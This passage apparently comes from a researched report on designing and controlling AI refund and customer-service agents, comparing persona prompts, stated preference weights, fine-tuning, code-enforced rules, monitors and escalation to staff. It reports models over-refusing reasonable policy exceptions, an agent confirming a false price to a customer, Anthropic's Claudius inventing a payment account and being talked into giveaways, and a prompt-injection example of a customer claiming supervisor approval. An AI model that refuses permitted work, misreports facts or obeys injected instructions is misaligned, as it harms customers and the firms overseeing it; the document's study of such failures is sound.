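The trolley test also shows that an agent ignores any group whose interests have zero weight in its weighted sum. The retailer may want the agent to ignore employees when it decides refunds, because refunds don't affect them. If the same agent later schedules staff, giving employees zero weight becomes dangerous.

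### Do newer models have stable preferences?

Most retailers would now use a much more capable model than Llama 3.1 8B. Foster runs Econbench, a public leaderboard of how rationally frontier models handle economic trade-offs. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models menus of investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. One choice was between a 5 percent return with a standard deviation of 10 percent and a 12 percent return with a standard deviation of 20 percent. They read open models' internal scores for each answer, and inferred the preferences of closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from repeated choices.

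All twelve models were risk averse, but to different degrees, so the choice of supplier affects which portfolio a client gets. The models almost always rejected an investment that was worse on both measures. Their rankings were also almost perfectly transitive, so a model that preferred A to B and B to C nearly always preferred A to C. Transitivity matters because a trading partner could drain money from an agent with circular preferences by charging it a little for each swap.

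However, moving an option to a different place in the menu could change the value a model gave it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly it preferred one of the other two. These effects changed the actual choice only when the model was nearly indifferent. Clear refund cases would probably be safe, then, but in a borderline one the decision could depend on whether the prompt lists "refund" or "refuse" first. (The models had to answer immediately with a single token, the smallest unit of text they produce. An agent that reasons first might do better or worse.)

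*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard et al., 2025) offers a more complete way to audit an agent's preferences. Its "litmus tests" give an agent tasks with conflicting goals, such as assigning work efficiently and sharing it equally. Each test scores how the agent trades off the goals, whether its choices are coherent (reliability), and how well it does the same task with only one goal (competency). The competency score is important because an agent that earns less profit may value something else or may just be bad at finding the profitable option.

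Among models released between May 2024 and November 2025, the newer ones were generally more competent and coherent. Rewording the patience test in 36 ways barely changed the result. Models that favoured equality in assigning work also showed more bias towards the US Democratic Party in two other evaluations. A preference measured on one task can therefore carry over to a very different one, so a company that picks a model for its attitude to equality may also be picking a political leaning.

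Better models do not necessarily have more neutral preferences. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper that adapts experiments on human biases, reports that larger and more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs. A new model might estimate the chance of fraud very well and still be too averse to the loss from it, as a person might be.

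### Training an agent on a stated objective

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested persona prompts and training on the same model, GPT-4o. They started with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. GPT-4o returned cooperation 98 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people in an earlier experiment, and its choices barely changed when the payoffs did. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated. A company that switches models may therefore change its agent's preferences even if it keeps the same prompt.

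The researchers then described the agent in the system prompt as either purely self-interested or morally motivated. Both versions still cooperated a great deal and responded little to the payoffs. The prompts contained no weights or decision procedure, and Lu and colleagues accept that more detailed instructions might produce the right behaviour. They did not pursue this because it would "hard-code decision rules" without changing the agent's underlying preferences. That matters less to a retailer, which needs correct refunds and can get them from hard-coded rules if the rules work.

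They wrote two training objectives as formulas. The self-interested agent maximises its expected payoff, given what it believes the other player will do. The moral agent maximises (1 − *κ*)*A* + *κB*, where *A* is that expected payoff, *B* is the payoff it would get if the other player followed the same strategy, and *κ* (kappa) is 0.5. The second term expresses Kant's idea that people should act as they would want everyone to act. Each agent trained on only 400 examples, which set out the calculation step by step.

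After training, the self-interested agent never returned cooperation in this game, while the moral agent did so 89 percent of the time. So a small set of examples can change behaviour a lot. But the self-interested agent always cooperated when it moved first, even though its own stated beliefs made this the wrong choice. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too many cases where cooperating first was best. In a trust game, which the training did not include, the same agent shared its gains 55 percent of the time, although a purely self-interested player would keep everything. A retailer that trains an agent mostly on cases of damaged kettles should not assume that the agent will weigh the late delivery of a suit in the same way.

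Training on a single preference may be easier than training on several at once. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model to several target levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. Risk aversion in their setup is one number, whereas Foster and Rawski tried to instil four weights and *ρ* together.

The side effects in Lu and colleagues' work were mixed. The trained model was less biased and harder to trick into breaking its safety rules, and its factual accuracy changed little. But the self-interested agent also changed in ways that had little to do with the games. Its stated willingness to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives was 87.5 out of 100 with a co-worker on board, but 20 with a family member. The original GPT-4o's scores were 71 and 66.

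In another experiment, pairs of agents set prices for competing products. With ordinary competition, the price would settle at 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. Under a prompt that encouraged undercutting, the original agents still priced above 1.47, the self-interested agents' prices were scattered around it, and the moral agents often priced slightly below it. Each pairing had only three runs, so the exact prices could easily change with more data. Even so, the experiment suggests that the objective a firm gives its pricing agent can affect what its customers pay.

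### Stating a preference or showing it

A company that cannot put its preferences into words could show the agent its past decisions instead. Ellis and Huang compared the two methods with 267 people and Claude Opus 4.5. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an agent that would choose on their behalf, and then chose from 13 new pairs. One agent received only the person's earlier choices, and another received only the written instructions. The researchers counted how often each agent's choices in the new pairs matched the person's own.

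An agent with no information about the person matched their choices 65 percent of the time. Written instructions raised this to 71 percent, and examples of the person's past choices raised it to 74 percent. Two well-selected past choices worked as well as the written instructions. The results were similar with GPT-5.4.

The three-point difference is small, and written instructions worked better for 28 percent of people. But people couldn't tell which method suited them. When the researchers asked each person to pick one of the two agents, 56 percent of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the better one, which is not reliably better than chance. Managers may also be wrong when they are confident that their written policy captures what they want.

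The most useful result for a retailer is probably that Claude can write the instructions from past choices. Ellis and Huang had it describe each person's preferences based on that person's 13 earlier choices. An agent given only this description matched 73 percent of the time, about as often as an agent given the choices themselves. A retailer could have Claude write a similar description from a sample of old refund decisions, and managers could read and correct it before any agent acts on it.

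They would need to correct it, because past choices include mistakes. In the experiment, a person's own choice between lotteries counted as right by definition, but a clerk's refund decision can be wrong. If clerks used to refuse valid claims more often when customers wrote in poor English, an agent that learns from their decisions will tend to do the same, and it will score well on any test that counts agreement with the clerks as success. The clerks will also have disagreed with one another, so their records reflect a mix of preferences that perhaps none of them held.

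Giving an agent both past choices and written instructions does not remove the problem. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49 percent. A retailer that supplies both a new policy and a file of old decisions should therefore say which takes priority.

### Values that nobody has written down

Foster told Ivey Business School that most firms have not worked out what their values are, let alone codified them precisely enough to instruct a model. This is a serious practical difficulty for the approach. The marketing department may think that a wrongful refusal costs the retailer 300 dollars in lost business, while the finance department thinks it costs 20. If a wrongful payment costs 50 dollars, the agent should pay when the chance of a valid claim is above 14 percent using marketing's figure, but only when it is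 above 71 percent using finance's. Foster and Rawski acknowledge that values in organisations often emerge from argument and change over time, and that their method assumes leaders can state them in advance.

Having to choose a number at least makes people state their disagreement, which a persona prompt lets them avoid. Foster and Rawski add that if someone contests a decision, managers can trace it back to the weights and adjust them. That claim is too strong for a fine-tuned model, because the firm knows the weights it aimed for and can estimate the average weights behind a thousand choices, but it can't tell from either why the agent refused a particular customer.

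The scenarios were also much tidier than refund requests because they gave the exact dollar amount each group would gain or lose. When a customer requests a refund for a suit that arrived too late for a funeral, the agent has to estimate how much harm the delay caused before it can weigh that harm. If the estimate is wrong, the agent can make a bad decision even with perfect weights.

A weighted sum also allows every interest to be traded against the others. If the weight on profit is high enough, the formula will recommend refusing a plainly valid claim. But the retailer has promised the customer a refund, and the amount it would save by breaking that promise shouldn't count. Stated weights are therefore best kept for requests the policy leaves open, such as the one about the working kettle in the crushed box.

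## The case for fixed rules, narrow authority and escalation to people

Most refund requests don't require weighing interests. If the policy gives customers 30 days to return an unused kettle and a customer asks on day 12, ordinary software can approve the refund by comparing two dates. People who favour fixed rules conclude that reliability should come from the system around the model, in which software applies the policy, permissions limit what the agent can do, and cases that meet stated conditions go to a person. The persona prompt then affects only how the agent's replies sound.

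This view starts from the assumption that AI will "sometimes fail or be fooled", as Steve Wilson, who founded the list of AI risks kept by the open-source security community OWASP, puts it in an OWASP announcement (2026). He advises putting enforceable controls around what AI can access, decide and do. Fixed rules are meant to make the outcome depend less on the model's judgement, whereas designing a personality or specifying preferences is meant to improve that judgement.

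### A refund agent in separate parts

The retailer could divide the work like this:

1. The model reads the customer's message and fills in a form with the order number, the item and the reason for the request, which it picks from a fixed list ("changed mind", "arrived damaged", "arrived late", "other"). A last field holds any circumstance the list doesn't cover.
2. Ordinary code looks up the order and checks the delivery date, the price, the receipt and whether the retailer has already refunded the item. It takes these facts from the retailer's records, never from the message.
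3. If the case matches a named exception, the code sends it to staff. Exceptions might include the reason "other", anything in the last field, a third claim in 90 days, or a message that contradicts the order record.
4. Otherwise the code applies the policy. It pays valid claims of up to 100 dollars and refuses the rest.
5. The model writes the reply, using the outcome the code gives it.

The persona belongs in step 5. The retailer should probably keep it out of step 1, because a model told to be generous might more readily read a vague complaint as "arrived damaged", and the persona would then affect the decision.

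If the code is correct, an agent built this way can't pay 900 dollars, refund the same kettle twice or pay a claim from last year, however persuasive the customer is. Two requests with the same form and the same order record get the same answer, so the only noise in the decision comes from step 1. A manager who changes the limit from 30 days to 45 knows which decisions will change.

The model can still misread a message. If a customer writes, "The box was crushed but luckily the kettle isn't damaged," and the model enters "arrived damaged", the code will apply the rule for broken goods to a kettle that works. If the model gets the reason wrong in 2 percent of 10,000 messages a month, 200 forms will contain an error. Fewer than 200 decisions will be wrong, because an unused kettle on day 12, for example, qualifies for a refund whatever the reason. If three quarters of the misread requests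 would get the same answer anyway, 50 decisions will be wrong. The agent could reduce that number by asking customers to confirm what it has entered.

The code can also be wrong. If a programmer counts the 30 days from the order instead of the delivery, the retailer will refuse every valid claim made more than 30 days after the order. This biases its decisions without adding noise, but anyone who reads the line of code can find the mistake, and one correction fixes every later case.

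A payment limit doesn't stop the agent from telling customers something false. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a case at the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap. A typo in an email suggested that a subscription would go from 66 dollars for 48 rolls to 69.50 dollars for 24, when the new price was still for 48. When a customer asked about it, the company's agent confirmed the wrong price, and the company suspended the agent. To avoid this, the retailer could use code to insert every price and date in step 5 and let the model write only the words around them. That wouldn't help if the records contained the same typo.

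### Testing enforcement in code

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested a similar approach on a public benchmark of simulated customer service. They translated an airline's and a retailer's written policies into formal rules, and a monitor outside the model checked each action against them before it took effect. When the monitor blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could try again. Three models attempted 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, four times each, with and without the monitor. The agents had the written policy in their prompts in both conditions.

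| Tasks | Success in a single run, without → with monitor | Success in all four runs, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, all three models | 74.7% → 81.5% | 58.0% → 67.3% |
| Airline, GPT-5.2 | 63.0% → 77.5% | 34.0% → 62.0% |
| Airline, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% → 81.0% | 76.0% → 68.0% |
| Retail, all three models | 86.3% → 87.4% | 71.9% → 74.6% |

The monitor helped GPT-5.2 a great deal on the airline tasks and made little difference in retail. Gemini's drop amounts to four tasks out of 50, which could be chance. The gains came from the cases where the monitor had something to block. In the 33 airline combinations of task and model where it stopped at least one action, success in all four runs rose by 45.5 percentage points. Average running time and cost rose by only a few percent, so the checks themselves are cheap. (Somebody still has to write the rules.)

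Even with the monitor, the agents failed at least one run in four on about a third of the airline tasks. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some tasks in this benchmark require the agent to refuse and others require it to make the right change. A monitor that can block wrong changes still can't make the agent carry out the right one.

A monitor that checks only payments cannot catch wrongly refused refunds, because the agent never attempts a payment when it refuses a claim. Suppose the agent makes 100 wrongful payments and 100 wrongful refusals a month, and the monitor stops 80 of the payments. Errors fall from 200 to 120, but 100 of those 120 are wrongful refusals, so the errors are now biased against customers. The five-step design avoids this because the code decides refusals as well.

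Some rules also depend on what people said, such as the airline rules that required the customer's reason for cancelling. *PolicyGuard* (2026) argues that existing guards look only at the action the agent is about to take, so they can't tell whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity or got a clear yes before booking. It proposes a second model that compares the whole conversation with a checklist. That might catch more mistakes, but a language model would again be deciding whether the agent followed the policy, and its judgments would be noisy.

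### Limits on what the agent can reach

Limits on what an agent can do matter most when the other checks fail. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a weakness that lets unexpected or manipulated model output cause damaging actions, whatever made the model malfunction. It names three causes. The refund agent would have excessive functionality if its payment tool could also issue gift cards, and excessive permissions if its database login could edit every customer's orders when it only needs to read one. It would have excessive autonomy if it could make large payments without anyone's approval.

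The most useful advice from OWASP is to have the downstream system, here the payment system, decide whether an action is allowed, instead of leaving that to the model. Customers can put instructions in their messages, such as a line claiming that a supervisor has already approved the refund, which security researchers call prompt injection. If this leads the agent to request a refund that isn't allowed, the payment system will still refuse it.

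OWASP also recommends limiting how many actions an agent can take in a given period, though it warns that this only reduces the damage. For the refund agent, a limit on each payment isn't enough. With a ceiling of 100 dollars per refund and 10,000 requests a month, it could lose up to 1 million dollars a month if someone fooled it into paying every request. If valid refunds normally total 250,000 dollars a month, or about 8,300 a day, a daily ceiling of 12,000 dollars would rarely interrupt ordinary business and would stop the excess payments within hours.

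SC Media reports that excessive agency ranks third in OWASP's 2026 list, up from sixth in 2025, and that OWASP checked the new list against thousands of real incidents.

### A shop that a language model ran

The best-documented example of a model with broad commercial discretion comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, helped set up the shop and restocked the shelves. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Its system prompt made it the owner of a vending machine and gave it the task of generating profits.

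Claudius had a clear goal in its prompt, but it still made poor decisions and lost money. It quoted prices for metal cubes without research and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When a customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for 15 dollars, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. When one of them pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25 percent staff discount, Claudius announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

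Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a longer phase with the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and stock records that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could send payment links to let customers pay before it ordered anything. Its prompt included an instruction to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It still could not make purchases itself and had to go through a person. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London.

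Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash that acted as chief executive. It set sales targets, told Claudius that every financial decision needed its approval, and banned prices with a margin below 50 percent. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, so the shop gave up revenue in other ways. On some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence".

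Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, which fits Pan and colleagues' warning that such agents tend to fail together. The title of chief executive was a poor substitute for a control. The ban on low margins was a message from one agent to another, and Anthropic doesn't describe any software that enforced it. Code that rejected any price below cost would have stopped the shop from selling cubes at a loss, whoever asked for them.

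Anthropic counts making Claudius follow procedures among the changes that helped most, and concludes that "bureaucracy matters". This supports fixed rules, but Anthropic is reporting on its own model. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the procedures, because Anthropic also changed the model, the prompts and the tools during the same period, and its employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. The procedures were also instructions in a prompt, so the experiment is better evidence for favouring procedures over character than for writing rules in code instead of prompts.

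Claudius still made mistakes in situations its procedures didn't cover. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the set-up, they found ways to get free goods. Narrow permissions would have kept Claudius from completing the contract or the hire, though perhaps not from promising them.

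### Salesforce turns to fixed steps

Salesforce, which sells business software, has also moved towards fixed rules. In October 2025 it presented Agent Script, a language for programming fixed steps into agents built with its Agentforce product. Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the language allows "more determinism and more control". In December, The Information reported that Salesforce executives' trust in language models had declined. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive at the company, cited the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore specific instructions, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*.

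Salesforce disputes that it has lost trust in LLMs. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of its AI business, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the company wants more control over how agents carry out a process. He said models become less consistent as workflows get more complex, and that in finance or healthcare "90% consistency is not okay". His account differs from the claim of lost trust more in tone than in substance. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) describes the same division of labour as the refund design, in which models interpret what a customer wants and fixed logic carries out the critical actions.

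Salesforce sells these tools and hasn't published error rates for agents with and without them in any of these accounts. Its change of direction is still informative, because it had promoted Agentforce on the basis of what language models could do and had little commercial reason to understate their abilities.

Salesforce has also had a fixed rule fail. Its *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes an internal service agent that recommended competitors' software to customers. The company gave it a fixed rule, "Never mention another company's product," and the agent became useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while "maintaining your identity as a Salesforce employee". That is close to a persona prompt, and Salesforce says it worked. But the problem concerned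 what the agent said, and the right answer depended on why the customer was asking. The customer's reasons don't affect a check such as whether a kettle arrived within the last 30 days.

### If the rules are enough, why use a model?

If code makes the decision, the retailer may not need a language model. A web form with a drop-down menu could collect the order number and the reason. If customers are willing to fill in the form, a model adds cost and a new source of error, because it can misread what they write.

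But many customers will write an email instead, often about two items, perhaps in Portuguese, with the reason for the request in the fourth paragraph. A model can usually turn that email into a form, which code can't do reliably. In the refund design, the model does the reading and writing, which rules do badly. Salesforce recommends a similar split, with simple logic for routing, validation and permissions, and the model's reasoning for ambiguity, trade-offs and conversation.

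### Cases the rules don't fit

A more serious objection is that companies want agents for the exceptions, where rules give bad answers. This assumes that a model with more freedom would handle exceptions better, which isn't obvious. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people and 13 models ten scenarios, each with a policy and a reason to break it. In one, a shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that was already torn when it arrived. Most people (72.7 percent) would process the return, but the models refused in the vast majority of runs. In another, a friend has asked for flour costing no more than 10 dollars, and the shop charges one cent more. Nearly all the people (92.3 percent) would buy the flour, but the models mostly wouldn't.

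OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and severity, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. Asking models to reason from virtue ethics, which is close to asking for good character, barely reduced refusals. GPT-4o still declined to buy the flour and suggested that spending the extra cent could be a minor breach of integrity.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 50 people's explanations of their choices reduced the average gap between its refusal rates and people's from 42.6 to 15.9 percentage points. On scenarios outside its training, the gap was 23.6 points. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025) proposes a cheaper method, a prompt that has the model identify the user's goal, classify the rule, weigh the outcomes and justify its decision. Those steps are themselves rules of conduct, so this way of making the model flexible still relies on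 a procedure.

These results are limited because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to answer yes or no, with no option to ask a supervisor. The people were members of the public who lost nothing by being generous, so their answers aren't necessarily what a retailer should want. Still, the models were much stricter than Claudius. DiSorbo and colleagues gave them an explicit policy and a single question, whereas Claudius had a general goal and customers who kept asking. If a model's leniency depends this much on the set-up, a retailer has good reason not to rely on it to decide exceptions.

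Defenders of fixed rules answer this objection by sending exceptions to people. The retailer's policy requires returns to be in original condition, which conflicts with "arrived damaged", so the retailer could list that conflict as an exception and send the torn shirt to a clerk. If clerks approve nearly all such returns, the retailer can make approval the rule, and later cases won't need a clerk.

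The price is staff time. If 300 of the 10,000 monthly requests go to clerks and each takes five minutes, the retailer needs 25 hours of work a month. If 3,000 do, it needs 250 hours, or about one and a half full-time clerks. A company that cuts its staff too far may have nobody suitable to escalate to. The chief executive of the payments company Klarna, which had used AI to replace much of its customer service, told Bloomberg that putting too much weight on cost had led to "lower quality" and that the company would invest in human support, as Fortune (2025) reported. (Whether clerks reviewing such cases make good decisions is a separate question.)

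Escalation also works only if the agent notices the exception. If the model enters only "arrived late" for the man whose suit arrived the day after the funeral, the code will refuse his request because the delay was shorter than five days, and no clerk will read his message. The model has to record the funeral in the last field of the form. The retailer can test this by collecting 200 old requests in which clerks made an exception and counting how many the model flags. It can then set the model to flag generously, since an unnecessary flag takes five minutes of a clerk's time.

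## Does a persona change what an agent decides, or only how it talks?

A persona can improve the refund agent's decisions only if it affects which requests the agent pays. If it affects only the wording of the replies, the company needs some other way to control decisions. In experiments, some personas greatly changed what agents did, while others changed their wording and nothing else that researchers could measure.

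### Two tests of hard bargaining

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace that the company ran for a week in December 2025 with 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers went into the agent's system prompt. With $100 each to spend, the agents haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the run whose trades the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

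Some employees asked for a friendly agent, while others wanted an aggressive one. Aggressive agents were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The items they sold went for about $6 more, but the owners had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which could also easily be chance.

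The choice of model made a clearer difference. In two of the market's four parallel runs, Anthropic randomly gave each employee either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned 2.68 dollars more than Haiku as the seller and paid 2.45 dollars less as the buyer. These gaps are large compared with the median price of 12 dollars, but the employees didn't notice them and rated deals by the two models as equally fair.

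One employee asked for an agent that talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck". The agent stayed in character throughout and bought a folding bike for 65 dollars from an agent running on Opus. When an agent running on Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer, the price was 38 dollars. This one comparison proves little, but the price difference is consistent with the averages.

The result for aggressive instructions is weaker than it looks. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and they chose how aggressive their agents should be, so the aggressive agents may have differed in other ways. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for aggressive buyers, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from paying about 3.30 dollars less to paying about 4.50 dollars more. The data are therefore consistent with aggression saving buyers more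 than Opus did. Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which the way people prompted their agents did affect results.

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, themselves assigned the agents' personalities and got a very different result. They had pairs of agents bargain over consumer products, with 100 negotiations per model in each condition. The prompt for low agreeableness consisted of seven adjectives, beginning "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish". A milder version described the agent as direct, candid, sceptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

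| Model | High agreeableness | No persona | Low agreeableness, mild wording | Low agreeableness, harsh wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 37 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60 | 31 | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26 | 18 | 7 | 0 |

(The paper also gives 40 percent for Claude without a persona, which would still leave large effects.)

The harsh adjectives made the agents rude and also changed their decisions, mainly whether they accepted an offer. GPT-4o agents with the unkind persona moved away from their opening offer in 90 percent of negotiations, nearly as often as agents without a persona, but they almost never accepted an offer.

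Several differences could explain why personality mattered so much here and so little in Anthropic's market. The adjectives were much harsher than an instruction to negotiate hard, and both the buyer and the seller had them. Anthropic's agents also had price limits from their owners and could turn to other traders when a negotiation stalled. A refund agent is in some ways closer to the bargaining pairs, since it deals with one customer at a time and has to say yes or no. A manager who describes the agent as "tough" to discourage fraud could get many more refusals than intended, including of valid claims.

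### The same persona in a different task

Keluskar and colleagues also gave the harsh adjectives to teams of three agents writing software and teams of five developing research ideas. The teams' conversations became hostile. In the coding teams that ran on GPT-4o, disagreements rose from almost none of the classified remarks to 45 percent. A language model then judged how many milestones each team had reached.

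In coding, Claude's average barely changed (12.1 to 12.4 milestones). GPT-4o fell from 10.9 to 9.5 and DeepSeek from 10.7 to 8.8, but neither drop was statistically significant. Grok-3 fell significantly, from 14.4 to 10.9. In research, Claude's average again barely changed, while the other three fell significantly: GPT-4o from 10.5 to 3.5, Grok-3 from 17.0 to 11.8, and DeepSeek from 9.7 to 5.8.

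Keluskar and colleagues' explanation is that a program has to obey the rules of its programming language however badly the agents writing it get on, whereas a research proposal has no similar constraint. That is plausible, but the coding test had only five tasks, too few to tell whether GPT-4o's drop in coding was real. The drop was 0.51 on Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the usual spread of scores), which would be large enough to matter if it were real. With the mild wording, GPT-4o's research score also recovered most of the way, to 8.9, so part of the damage came from the insulting adjectives rather than from low agreeableness itself.

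If the explanation is right, the retailer can control the persona's effect through the agent's design. Checking the receipt and delivery date in code limits the effect of an unkind persona, much as a programming language does. The persona can affect the answer more when the model decides whether a crushed box counts as damage.

The story a task is set in can matter even more than the persona. For *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) wrote three investigation games with the same structure. In each, the agent worked through four stages and could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move to another place. The agent investigated a disease outbreak in one game, a computer fault in another, and a jewel theft in a mansion in the third. Three models played all three games with ten personas, such as "methodical" or "confident", for a total of 1,890 sessions.

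The researchers found that the story explained between 5 and 31 times as much of the variation in how much the agents read, talked and tested as the persona did. The agents talked most in the medical game, read most in the computer game and tested most in the mansion. Reading more in the computer game was associated with more success for all three models, but talking more in the medical game and testing more in the mansion were each associated with less success for two of the three.

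Within a single game, the personas made a large difference. For one model in the medical game, the success rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the persona. But the effects didn't carry over from one game to another. When the researchers trained a program to recognise the ten personas from an agent's behaviour in one game, it identified them correctly in another game 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

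The ratio of 5 to 31 also depends on what the researchers chose to compare. The personas were learning styles, which are fairly mild. A set that included "very unkind" might have explained more. Still, the result should make a company cautious about copying its refund agent's persona to an agent that answers insurance claims. It also suggests that the retailer should look at the rest of its prompt. Telling the agent that it works for the fraud team instead of the customer-care team might change its decisions more than any adjective describing its personality.

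### What agents say about themselves

Asking an agent about itself is not a reliable way for a company to check whether its persona has worked. The psychometric research described earlier found that prompts can shift a model's questionnaire scores, but Serapio-García's own warning that a model may describe itself as agreeable and behave otherwise turns out to be well founded.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and then tested their behaviour on tasks adapted from psychology. To measure risk-taking, for example, they had the models decide how many cards to turn over when some cards won points and others lost them. To measure sycophancy, they had the models answer a moral dilemma, then showed them the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether they changed their answers.

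Only about 24 percent of the links between a personality trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better, but only one, Qwen3 235B, was clearly above chance. Prompting a model to be agreeable strongly raised its agreeableness score but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy (a coefficient of 0.03, p = 0.67).

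One possible defence of the questionnaires is that they were written for people and ask about the wrong things. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this with 300 new items about habits typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were stable and fell into five clear factors. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the models to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them.

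The average correlation between how the models described themselves and how people rated them was 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. People and a panel of language models agreed reasonably well when rating the same replies (0.51), so unreliable ratings don't explain the low correlation. Raters judged caution, the factor closest to the retailer's concerns, more reliably than any other, yet the correlation between their ratings and the models' self-descriptions on that factor was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded.

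Contreras's result shows that an agent's description of itself is poor evidence of what it does. If the retailer writes "you are cautious" in the prompt and the agent then scores high on a caution questionnaire, the score shows only that the agent can repeat its prompt. To find out whether the agent is cautious with money, the retailer has to check how much it pays. The result doesn't show that a persona has no effect, because Contreras studied the models' default behaviour and didn't give them personas.

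### From a description to an action

An agent may understand its persona but fail to act on it, because it doesn't work out what the description implies for the choice it has to make. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) found such a gap in a world-conquest board game similar to Risk. The study used 50 personas, from a retired intelligence officer to a giggling child. Before play began, the language model gave weights to rules of thumb, such as attacking a region where it had at least twice as many units as the defender. Software then chose moves at random in proportion to those weights.

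While in character, the model either set the weights directly or answered a questionnaire, with items about preferring quiet or contested regions, for example. A fixed table converted the questionnaire answers into weights. A separate model had rated how much each persona sounded like a strategic thinker. When GPT-4o answered the questionnaire, that rating correlated with success in the game at 0.49 in one tournament and 0.40 in the other. When it set the weights directly, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.05.

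The persona predicted how well an agent played only after the researchers had translated its attitudes into actions. Even then the match was loose, and a persona that feared throwing things away came fifth. The players with direct weights also had more stable rankings from one tournament to the next than the questionnaire players. The direct weights differed in ways that affected play, but the differences had little to do with the persona descriptions. This may be the worst combination for a retailer, because the persona would change decisions in a direction nobody could have predicted by reading its description.

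For the refund agent, "cautious" might translate to asking for a photograph when the claim is above 40 dollars.

In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a setting closer to ordinary commerce. They built copies of six kinds of website, including a shop, a restaurant guide and a flight-booking site, and gave four agents 14 tasks such as buying headphones or choosing a café. In the prompt, they told the agent that it was acting for a user called Sarah, who had either an abstract value, such as frugality or tradition, or a concrete preference, such as vegan products or cost savings. Some runs had neither. They analysed the 427 runs in which the agent reached the final page.

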